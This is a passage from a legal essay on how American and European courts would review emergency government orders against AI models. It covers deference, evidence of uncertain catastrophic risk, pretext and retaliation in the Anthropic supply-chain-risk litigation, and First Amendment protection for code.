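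By November the majority had changed, and in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* the Court suspended New York's limits of 10 or 25 worshippers in areas with high infection rates, again by five to four. It applied strict scrutiny because shops and other businesses that the state called essential had no such cap. In April 2021, in *Tandon v. Newsom*, it did the same for California's limits on prayer meetings in private homes.

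There are two explanations for the change. One is that time had passed. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in the New York case that deference was no longer due as the country approached a second calendar year of the pandemic. The other is that Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg in October, which was enough to turn a minority of four into a majority of five. This second explanation makes the cases weaker evidence for a rule that deference expires after some months.

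None of these rulings denied that the pandemic was an emergency. The Court compared the restriction on worship with the rules for comparable activities and asked why worship was treated less favorably. A developer whose model was shut down while similar models stayed on sale would make the same comparison, as Anthropic did in June. This argument would be strongest if the order restricted a right that triggers strict scrutiny. Under rational basis review, a government can usually address one danger without addressing similar ones at the same time.

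### The argument for deference

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule give the fullest defence of judicial restraint in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) and *The Executive Unbound* (2010). They argue that officials make mistakes in an emergency, but judges who overrule them will on average make worse ones, because the executive can act faster, has secret information and expert staff, and answers to voters. The case for deference is weaker if any of these advantages is missing.

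The need for speed is the most intuitive reason for courts to defer to the government in an emergency. Menon (2026), in *Clarity Before Crisis*, applies this to bank failures, where delaying a rescue by a day or two can spread the collapse. Courts review past events and hear both sides, so the facts have often changed by the time they rule. But Menon also thinks that vague statutes tempt officials to overreach, and he would prefer that Congress define in advance what triggers emergency action.

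Lindsay Wiley and Vladeck answered the argument from speed in a 2020 essay on the pandemic. They pointed out that suspending normal review presupposes a crisis that will soon be over, and makes little sense for one that lasts indefinitely. Courts can also move quickly when they have to. In the Alien Enemies Act case, the Venezuelans filed their petition on 16 April 2025, and the Supreme Court ordered the government not to deport them shortly before 1 a.m. on 19 April.

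The argument that the government must act quickly is strongest for an order to shut down an AI system. If someone is using a model to attack a hospital network, a judge should probably let the order stand for the first few days. The urgency fades after that, so it does not justify a judge still taking the government's word in the third week. The argument hardly supports a licensing ban, because a large training run takes months and the government has time to go to Congress.

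Posner and Vermeule's argument from secrecy is that a president may act on intelligence he cannot reveal, and that a trial risks exposing it. David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, replied in *The Constitution of Law* (2006) that judges who accept this without question create a "grey hole". The person affected gets a hearing, but it is so weak that the government can do nearly what it likes. He considers this worse than no hearing, because it gives lawless power the appearance of law. He favours new institutions as an alternative to full disclosure or blind trust. One example is the British tribunal in which security-cleared lawyers test secret evidence on behalf of people who cannot see it.

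The government has good reason to keep some information about AI secret. Publishing its classified hacking tests, for example, would help attackers. But the company is usually the only party that can fix a flaw in its model, so hiding the details from it may leave the danger in place. A judge could reasonably ask why officials had not told the company's cleared staff what they found. Rozenshtein adds that if the government uses its own AI systems to assess a threat, even the officials who ordered the shutdown may be unable to explain how those systems reached their conclusion. Dyzenhaus's tribunal would not solve this problem.

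Of the premises behind judicial deference, the government's greater expertise fits AI least well. In the pandemic, health departments plainly knew more about the virus than churches did. But Anthropic built Fable, could test it in any way it liked, and had engineers who understood its safeguards better than almost anyone in Washington. The government had its own testing centre and probably knew more about foreign hackers. A careful judge might therefore defer to officials about who is trying to misuse a model, but much less about what the model can do.

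This is not a reason to defer to the company, which loses money whenever its model is off the market and so has a strong incentive to find its own product safe. Wiley and Vladeck argued that ordinary review can take account of expert evidence and of a crisis, and that abandoning it removes the government's incentive to produce any evidence. Ordinary review seems a better starting point than *Jacobson* when both parties are well informed and have a stake in the outcome, though the judge must still weigh scientific claims that nobody can yet settle.

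Political accountability was central to Roberts's opinion in *South Bay*. Posner and Vermeule go further and think that elections and public opinion restrain modern presidents more than courts do. But neither gave much help to the Japanese Americans in *Korematsu*, who were a small and unpopular minority. The law barred those born in Japan from becoming citizens, so they couldn't vote.

Large AI companies need a judge less than most people who challenge emergency powers, because they can hire lobbyists, speak to journalists and rely on customers to complain. But voters cannot hold a president to account for a decision whose reasons are secret. Somin argued in 2020, in a passage that Wiley and Vladeck quote, that normal judicial review makes it harder to use an emergency as a pretext for restricting rights. That argument applies to a president who shuts down one company's model and leaves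 its rivals alone.

Glass doubts that politics restrains presidents much when the two parties disagree about whether an emergency exists. In 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end the border emergency but could not override Trump's veto. Glass therefore wants judges to interpret "national emergency" as they would any other phrase, at least for disputed domestic emergencies. In the ordinary sense, an emergency is sudden, grave and in need of an immediate response. Glass concedes that judges might divide along party lines too, and that a president might ignore them. In 1942 Franklin Roosevelt let it be known that he would have captured German saboteurs shot if a military tribunal convicted them, whatever the Supreme Court ruled.

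Under Glass's definition, whether an AI threat counts as an emergency would depend heavily on what triggered it. A newly discovered ability to disable power stations would qualify. A general fear of future models probably would not, because researchers have warned about the danger for years, and Glass excludes climate change partly because it was foreseen. Barnett's case for acting before the signals are clear is an argument for legislation, but on this reading it is a poor basis for declaring an emergency.

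### Breaking the law and asking for approval afterwards

Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, rejects the choice between deference and strict review because when judges stretch the law to fit a crisis, it stays stretched afterward. Justice Robert Jackson made this point in his *Korematsu* dissent, warning that the principle the Court had approved "lies about like a loaded weapon". In a 2003 article, *Chaos and Rules*, Gross proposed that in extreme cases officials should act illegally, admit it openly, and let the public decide what follows. Congress might ratify the act or protect the officials from lawsuits, a president might pardon them, or a jury might convict them. The nearest American example is Lincoln, who enlarged the army without authority in spring 1861 and obtained Congress's approval that August.

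Dyzenhaus objects that officials who expect forgiveness will stop treating the law as a limit. A frightened public may approve almost anything, so ratification could become a formality.

Gross's proposal would work for a compute seizure, which can be over in a day, leaving compensation and punishment to be argued about afterwards. It might not work for a shutdown order, because the company has to cooperate and may refuse if it is told openly that the order is illegal. It would fail for a licensing ban, which depends on courts punishing people who train models without a licence, because no court would convict anyone of disobeying a rule that the government admits it had no power to make.

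The public would also struggle to judge the result. Lincoln's critics could see that there was a war, but if officials seize a data centre and no catastrophe follows, the seizure may have prevented one or there may never have been any danger.

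## How courts weigh evidence of an uncertain catastrophe

A court reviewing an order against an AI system would have to weigh the danger before anyone could know whether it was real. Officials defending a licensing ban might have no past disaster to cite and no agreed way to calculate the odds of a first one. Some experts would testify that the danger was imaginary. American courts have dealt with similar gaps in evidence for fifty years, mostly in cases about pollution, chemicals and nuclear power.

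Those cases arose under the APA or under statutes with their own rules for judicial review. A company challenging an export control order like the June 2026 letter could not rely on them directly, because Congress has barred most APA review of export controls. The cases matter most for a licensing ban that an agency imposes by regulation under another law.

### Acting before anyone is hurt

In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in steps over five years. The Clean Air Act let the agency regulate any additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in large amounts, but researchers could not isolate the effect of exhaust fumes because people also absorbed lead from food, and small children from old paint. The manufacturers argued that the agency had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm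 was probable.

The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town that then escapes unharmed, so a law about danger lets officials act before harm occurs. He also held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small chance of great harm can be enough. The lack of an earlier disaster did not count against the agency, because Congress had wanted to prevent one.

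Government lawyers would quote *Ethyl* in an AI case, but Wright set limits. He cited a 1975 decision that let regulators give minimal attention to the worst kind of nuclear reactor accident because it was so unlikely. He also stressed that the agency had ordered a gradual reduction rather than a ban. He relied heavily on *Reserve Mining* (1975), in which a company was dumping asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, the source of several towns' drinking water. No one had proved that swallowing the fibres causes cancer, so the court gave the company a reasonable time to stop instead of shutting it down at once. Under this approach, thin evidence of a grave danger supports a staged or partial measure better than an outright ban.

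The result also depended on the wording of the statute. Wright contrasted "will endanger" with "adverse effect" in another section of the same Act, which he read as requiring proof of actual harm. IEEPA uses the word "threat", which is closer to "endanger". The allocation power in the Defense Production Act depends on scarcity and defence needs, so evidence that a model is dangerous might not be relevant to it.

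Judge Malcolm Wilkey, dissenting, objected more to the agency's handling of the science than to precaution. The agency had dismissed one study for failing to account for other sources of lead, then relied on studies with the same flaw. He called the result "a blind stab through a curtain of ignorance". An AI developer could make a similar complaint if officials treated a test result as alarming in its model but ignored the same result in a rival's.

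### How large the risk must be

Benzene, an industrial chemical, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, although it had little evidence about harm at 10. Its policy for cancer-causing substances was to assume that no level was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit companies could feasibly meet.

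The U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's benzene rule in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality of four justices, said that OSHA first had to find a "significant" risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well want to reduce a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene will be fatal. He left OSHA to decide where between those extremes a risk becomes significant.

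He also put the burden of proof on the agency, which had to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not". OSHA had to show that a significant risk, perhaps one in a thousand, probably existed, not that any particular worker would probably die. A government defending a licensing ban would likewise have to prove only that unlicensed training probably carried a large enough chance of catastrophe to matter, even if catastrophe itself was unlikely.

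Stevens was writing about risks to individual workers, and the case gives no figure for a danger to a whole population. The government could combine the case with *Ethyl* and point out that a one-in-a-million chance of killing 340 million Americans amounts, on average, to 340 deaths. The company would answer that nobody can measure odds that small, so the government's number is effectively arbitrary.

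The evidence OSHA had might have been sufficient if the agency had used it differently. An industry witness calculated that exposure at the existing limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, or roughly one death per 2,000 workers over a 45-year career. But OSHA rejected the estimate and relied on its general policy instead, and the Court reviewed only the findings the agency had made.

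An AI agency would repeat OSHA's mistake in the Benzene case if it justified a ban by saying that developers cannot prove their models safe. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. That was a sensible reason for a company to be careful, but it would not by itself establish a significant risk under Benzene. Congress could change this by putting the burden of proof on developers, as Stevens noted it had done for some toxic substances.

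The Benzene case gave agencies more leeway on scientific uncertainty. Stevens did not require anything close to scientific certainty, and he let agencies err on the side of protection if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported their assumptions. Justice Lewis Powell, who joined most of Stevens's opinion, added that where no known method gives a reasonable number, an agency may rely on the weight of expert testimony. That would help a government acting on AI risk. But Powell also wanted a rule's costs to bear a reasonable relationship to its benefits, which would help the AI companies.

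### Predictions at the frontiers of science

In the 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced an even longer-term uncertainty when it told the boards that licensed individual reactors to assume that buried waste would never leak. It admitted that this assumption might be wrong, since a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging could let water in.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise, "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be at its "most deferential". She also relied on the fact that the Commission had used the assumption for a limited purpose, balanced it with deliberately pessimistic figures elsewhere, and disclosed the main uncertainties. An agency that issued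 a confident forecast about AI and left out the doubts would have a weaker claim to deference.

In *Baltimore Gas*, deference allowed an activity to go ahead. Under O'Connor's reasoning, a court could also defer to a prediction that supports a ban, but a ban is more likely to restrict somebody's rights. Adler (2021) argues in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny* that courts should not defer to agencies on science as much as they usually do when a measure triggers a stricter constitutional test.

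In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means and may no longer accept an agency's reading just because it is reasonable. The same opinion says that the APA still requires deferential review of an agency's policymaking and factfinding, so *Baltimore Gas* remains good law. *Ethyl* is slightly weaker precedent now, because the court in that case gave "great deference" to the agency's reading of "will endanger". But Wright also based that reading on the ordinary meaning of the words, and a judge could still follow him.

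A year later, the Supreme Court confirmed its approach to technical judgments in a case about the environmental review of an 88-mile oil railway in Utah. The majority repeated the phrase "most deferential", according to the law firm Fredrikson. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) notes that the Court still required agencies to stay within a "zone of reasonableness", and that three justices upheld the review without deferring at all. The dispute was about how much an agency must study before approving a project, so the ruling only indirectly supports an agency that wants to stop one.

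In an AI case, a judge would decide independently whether "threat" in a statute can include a danger from models that do not exist yet. She would defer much more to the executive on whether a given model can help design a pathogen. She would give an intermediate amount of deference on how much risk justifies action. In the Benzene case, the Supreme Court itself decided that the statute required a significant risk, but let the agency decide, within reason, what counted as significant.

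### Precaution in European law

The precautionary principle, a general doctrine of EU law, lets authorities act against a risk before science has established it. American law has no general equivalent, though courts read some statutes in a precautionary way.

The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002). In 1998 the EU withdrew permission for farmers to add the antibiotic virginiamycin to animal feed to make livestock grow faster, because resistant bacteria might spread from animals to people and make related human medicines useless. Its own scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate risk. Pfizer, which made the product, sued and lost. The court held that authorities need not wait for proof that a risk is real, but may not act on a purely hypothetical one. They need a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allow, and if they depart from their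 experts' advice, they must give reasons of comparable scientific weight.

In 2021 the EU's highest court applied the precautionary principle to restrictions on pesticides that may harm bees. Bayer, one of the manufacturers, argued that the European Commission had acted on an incomplete assessment. The court answered that nobody can demand an exhaustive assessment when scientific uncertainty is the reason for precaution.

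The European test is easier for a government to meet than the one in the Benzene case, because officials do not have to show that a significant risk is more likely than not. They still need scientific support that existed when they acted. A European authority could probably justify some restriction on frontier models with laboratory results and a published account of how the danger might arise, but probably not with a thought experiment about a future superintelligence.

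### The suits to stop the Large Hadron Collider

In 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator on the French-Swiss border. They feared it might create a black hole or some other object that would destroy the Earth. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction, according to Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*.

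Wagner appealed and lost in *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2010). The Ninth Circuit held that he had no standing because he had not shown a "credible threat of harm" (quoted in Symmetry, *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court*, 2010). In any case, the US government did not control the collider.

A German citizen asked her country's courts to make the government oppose the experiments, and in 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to take up her complaint. It said that she had to explain coherently how the feared disaster could happen, however large it might be, and that a general distrust of established physics was not enough.

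In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson found that no suit in the controversy had got far enough for a judge to consider the danger itself. He also thought the usual test for a preliminary injunction "begins to unravel" when the alleged harm is the end of the planet, because almost any probability of losing everything seems to outweigh the harm from waiting. But a judge who ignored the claim for that reason could be disastrously wrong.

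Johnson proposed that judges examine the experts instead of the physics, asking whether their theories have changed, whether their work contains errors, and whether they have a stake in the answer. Physicists had once said that no accelerator could make a black hole. When newer theories suggested that the collider might, they gave different reasons for calling it safe.

In the collider suits, private citizens asked judges to stop a feared catastrophe, whereas in an AI case the government would already have acted and would be asking judges not to interfere. Wagner, a plaintiff in the collider suits, had to show a credible threat to get a hearing. A company whose model officials had shut down would have an obvious injury, and the agency would have to justify its order. The rulings against Wagner therefore do not show that governments are barred from acting on remote risks, and an agency with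 the right statute can regulate a danger too speculative to give a citizen standing.

Johnson's questions would still be useful, here for examining the government's experts. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the June order followed a private report from Amazon's chief executive to the treasury secretary. Rasser calls Amazon a competitor of Anthropic and says it is unclear whether any third party had checked the finding. A judge would want to know whether one had before relying on the finding.

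### What a record on AI would have to show

For a shutdown order, the most useful evidence would be tests of the model itself. Suppose officials showed that untrained people could complete a dangerous task with the model's help but failed without it, that other available models gave much less help, and that an independent laboratory got the same result. That would probably meet the *Benzene* standard, even without an estimate of the chance of an attack. An agency that also disclosed the tests' weaknesses would have a good claim to deference under *Baltimore Gas*.

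The public record behind the June order was much thinner, because officials relied on an unpublished evaluation. The government's testing centre has carried out more than 40 evaluations, so a court would probably accept its expertise. But Rasser puts its staff at roughly 30, and it may struggle to produce a full record in the days before an urgent order. The Benzene case suggests that evidence assembled after an order could support a new order but not justify the original one.

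Incidents are better evidence than tests that a danger is more than hypothetical. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to automate much of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. That disclosure and the company's 2026 admission about Fable's exploit code would both support controls on models' hacking abilities. But they provide little evidence about whether a future model could escape human control, and a judge should not treat evidence of dangerous hacking abilities as evidence of that risk.

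A licensing ban is harder to support because the models it concerns do not exist yet. The agency would have to show that dangerous abilities tend to appear as computing power grows, and explain why it drew the line where it did. Some of the danger is also indirect, since Barnett would restrain models that are not dangerous themselves but could speed up research into ones that are. Barnett expects disagreement about how risky such models would be. Each step in the argument needs its own evidence. In *Ethyl*, the EPA suspected that lead from exhausts settled in dust that children swallowed. The majority accepted this only as support for stronger evidence, and did not decide whether it would have been enough alone.

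The government might try to fill the gap with a survey of experts. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5%, which is fifty times Stevens's one in a thousand. The survey would help show that reputable scientists take the danger seriously, and so help meet the European test.

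The survey would do much less to justify one specific order. Respondents were estimating the danger from all future AI, not from a particular model or from training above a particular threshold. Their answers do not measure how far the order would reduce the danger, which Powell thought an agency had to show. The wording of the question also affected the result. When Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or disempowerment through loss of human control, the median answer was 10%, although that is only one way the broader outcome could happen. Most importantly, a judge reviews an agency's reasons, and a percentage contains none. A few experts who could explain how a particular model might cause a disaster, and answer questions about it, would help the government more than thousands of estimates.

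## When the stated danger is not the real reason

A government can have sound evidence that a model is dangerous and still lose in court because it acted for some other reason. Suppose a test shows that a model can help amateurs hack a water plant. Officials do nothing about it for months, then order a shutdown in the week the developer's chief executive insults the president. The evidence is still sound, but a judge will want to know why the officials acted on it then.

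### Error, pretext and retaliation

An official who misreads a test and shuts down a harmless model has made an error. The order may be unlawful, but he believed the reason he gave. Pretext means that the stated reason was not the real one. Retaliation means punishing someone for exercising a right, most often the right to speak. It usually needs a pretext, since an official can hardly cite the target's criticism as legal grounds for an order. But some officials retaliate openly, and others use pretexts to hide motives that are lawful but embarrassing.

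The leading case on pretext is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal records showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office, and that his staff had searched for another department willing to request it.

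In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court voted five to four to send back Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to add a citizenship question to the census, because his explanation was contrived. Chief Justice Roberts thought the Constitution allowed the question and that adding it was reasonable on the evidence. But courts review the reasons an agency gives, and that review serves no purpose if the agency invented them.

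This rule has limits. A judge may not reject a stated reason merely because officials also had unstated reasons, and normally may look into their motives only after a strong showing of bad faith. The rule is also part of APA review, so a company would struggle to use it against an export control order.

A retaliation claim rests on the First Amendment, so a company can bring one even when the government's action is exempt from the APA. Under the test that federal courts in the western states apply, the company must show that it engaged in protected speech or conduct, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing, and that the speech or conduct was a substantial motive for the response. The government must then prove that it would have done the same thing anyway, not merely that it could have.

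### A dispute over military use

*Anthropic v. Department of War* (the Defense Department's new name) is the fullest judicial test so far of a national security claim against an AI developer. It is only a partial guide to orders about AI risk, because the dispute was over the Pentagon wanting to use Claude for more things than Anthropic would allow.

The military had used a special version of Claude since March 2025, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

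In his ultimatum of 24 February 2026, Hegseth threatened both to use the Defense Production Act and to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Dario Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump announced his ban on federal use of Anthropic's products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the label. Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March and relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations.

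The two statutes behind the label differ in wording. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. Section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, gives a similar power but refers to "any person" instead of an adversary. Only challenges under section 4713 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so the section 3252 label came before Judge Lin in San Francisco.

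### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March, Judge Lin blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 label. She found, largely from officials' own written statements, that Anthropic was likely to prove retaliation (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Hegseth's post attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.

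The measures also went much further than the stated worry required. That worry was that Anthropic might interfere with military operations, and the Pentagon could have dealt with it by dropping Claude. As Lin pointed out, the president's ban would also have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website.

Government lawyers answered that the contract dispute was the real cause, because none of this would have happened if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Lin thought this was the wrong comparison. The government had to show that it would have done the same to a company that refused the terms but kept quiet. Anthropic had imposed the same restrictions from the start, and nobody had called it a saboteur until the dispute became public.

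She also found procedural faults. Anthropic had no notice of the factual case against it and first saw Michael's memo during the lawsuit. With notice, it could have corrected a basic mistake in the memo, the assumption that the company could alter or disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic has no access to the model once the military has installed it. Nor could the government claim urgency, since it had given itself six months to remove the software.

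Section 3252 also requires the secretary to decide in writing that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth asserted that none were available, but the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees did not discuss any alternatives.

Lin cited the census case in finding that the security rationale looked like a pretext. Nearly all the supporting documents dated from 2 and 3 March, after Hegseth had announced the result. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company was a likely saboteur.

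By the final judgment of 27 August, the government had narrowed its case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded its concession that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Government lawyers no longer argued that Anthropic could tamper with a model already in use. They relied instead on a loss of trust in the company, and still feared that it might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Judge Lin reasoned that if Anthropic might do this under any contract, it could not have avoided the label by accepting the Pentagon's terms, so its refusal of those terms did not by itself explain the label.

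The government also asked for the more lenient test that courts use when the state acts as an employer or customer rather than a regulator. Lin held that a boycott reaching private deals with no link to the military was regulation, and added that the government would lose even under the lenient test. Earlier in 2026 the Ninth Circuit had rejected a retaliation claim by federal workers' unions, but in that case the hostile remarks appeared only in a sheet of talking points, and the order itself had a legitimate security basis.

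### The government's case and the D.C. Circuit

The government had a better argument than its officials' social media posts suggest, because refusing to sell a product for certain uses is not obviously speech. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026) accepted that punishing such a refusal does not automatically violate the First Amendment, but treated the posts as close to an admission that the officials disliked what the company was saying.

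There was also a practical worry that a commander might discover in battle that Claude would refuse a request, as a commercial version had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. But he thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer is a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, which had supported the government in the Washington case.

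The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the government. In its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, three judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and compared the harms to each side without trying to answer them. In their view, Anthropic stood to lose money, perhaps a lot of it, but had not shown that the designation was silencing it. A stay would force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during a war. The judges cited *Trump v. Hawaii* and said they did not lightly override the Pentagon on national security.

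At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She and Judge Gregory Katsas ruled for the government on 25 September. Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered training Claude to refuse certain tasks to be manipulation in this sense, even without a bad motive. The ruling depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

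The majority also rejected the free speech and due process claims, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk Congress had in mind.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Part of the answer is in the statutes' wording. One statute refers to an "adversary" who may "sabotage" a system, which suggests an enemy agent. The other refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, which could include an honest supplier with firm views. This difference is presumably why the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

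But that difference concerns the supplier's motive, while a retaliation claim depends on the government's. A statute's breadth does not entitle an official to use it against a critic, so the wording cannot fully explain why Anthropic won its free speech claim in one court and lost it in the other.

The difference in scope between the two cases probably explains more. Lin was reviewing a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies, and their excessive scope was some of her best evidence of a wish to punish. The section 4713 designation covered only work for the Pentagon. A customer who doubts a product might well stop buying it and tell its contractors to do the same, whether or not the seller had talked to the press.

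The judges also differed over how far to trust the military. The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the fear that Claude's restrictions could interfere with military tasks. Lin asked for a concrete reason to expect sabotage and noted that the Pentagon tests each model before using it. Both the majority and Lin accepted that Anthropic cannot change a model after delivery but shapes it beforehand through training.

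The disagreement may not last, because Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former security officials supported the request, calling "conclusion first and justification later" the hallmark of pretext in a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

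The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No decision on the rehearing request is known as of early December 2026.

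In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction on 2 April, and the Ninth Circuit paused the appeal at both sides' request to await the D.C. Circuit's decision. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* said the government was expected to appeal the August judgment too, but no appeal is known. For now, the section 4713 designation is in force and the section 3252 designation is not.

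### A shutdown order against one company

A government that ordered a company to stop running a model would be acting as a regulator rather than a customer. It would have little claim to the lenient test for government customers, and a ruling against it would not force the military to keep an unwanted vendor. Lin's reasoning on retaliation would therefore be a better guide than the D.C. Circuit's, although her ruling does not bind other judges.

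Suppose three companies sell models with similar hacking abilities, and officials shut down only the one whose chief executive has criticised the president. That selectivity would matter most at the last step of the retaliation test, where the government has to prove that it would have issued the order even without the criticism. This is hard to prove if officials took no action against two other models that posed the same danger. The government could answer that the models are not alike, which would be convincing if officials had run the same tests on all three and found a difference.

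A company that had said nothing controversial would have a weaker claim, but the Constitution still forbids the government from singling someone out for no rational reason. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court let a homeowner sue a village for demanding a wider strip of her land than it asked of her neighbours before connecting her to the water supply. But in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Court refused to extend this protection to government employment, where decisions depend on case-by-case judgment. Officials would argue that assessing a frontier model depends on the same kind of judgment.

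Some evidence would point towards pretext:

- Officials announced the shutdown before anyone had written an assessment, or gave the job to someone already in a dispute with the company.
- They complained about the company's politics or publicity in the order itself or in the papers behind it. Stray remarks elsewhere count for less, as the unions found.
- The order went well beyond the danger, for example by also covering older models that nobody considered risky.
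- The government changed its reasons as the company answered them.

Other evidence would count against it:

- The worrying test results predated the quarrel, ideally from testers who did not know whose model they had.
- Officials had set a threshold in advance and checked rival models against it, even if only one failed.
- They told the company privately what was wrong and gave it time to fix the problem.
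- The order covered only the dangerous ability and ended once the company had dealt with it.

Continued government use of the model would be harder to interpret. Such use damaged the Pentagon's case because the supposed danger was the supplier itself. But if the danger is that criminals may misuse a model, officials can keep it for their own security staff and take it away from the public without contradicting themselves.

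The reports that AI companies publish on the dangers of their own models raise a similar difficulty, because those reports are speech. The First Amendment generally allows officials to use such a report as evidence that a model is dangerous. They would be retaliating only if they shut the model down because the company had embarrassed them by publishing the report.

A challenger who wins on pretext may not keep the model running for long. After the census ruling, Ross's department was free to try again with an honest explanation, although it ran out of time and dropped the question. Lin's March injunction likewise left the Pentagon free to take any lawful step it could have taken before the announcements of 27 February. If a model really is dangerous, officials who lose because of their motives can issue a new order based on the test results, though they would have to persuade a suspicious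 judge that those results were their real reason.

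## Free speech and bans on training or releasing models

A ban on a model can be challenged under the First Amendment even if officials sincerely believe the model is dangerous. The company would argue that the model, or the work of making it, is itself speech. A retaliation claim instead relies on what the company said about the government.

The strength of that claim depends on whether the activity is publishing a model's weights, training the model, researching it or providing its answers to users. As of early December 2026, no appeals court is known to have decided whether weights, training or a chatbot's answers count as speech, so judges would have to reason from older cases about computer code.

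### Publishing code and weights

In the 1990s, an American who wanted to post encryption software online needed an export licence. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit ruled for him 2–1. It held that source code was expressive in his field because cryptographers used it to state and test ideas. The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding precedent. The government relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place.

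The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that the First Amendment protects source code. A law professor had sued because he wanted to post encryption code on his website. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It left a lower court to decide whether the export rules were still valid.

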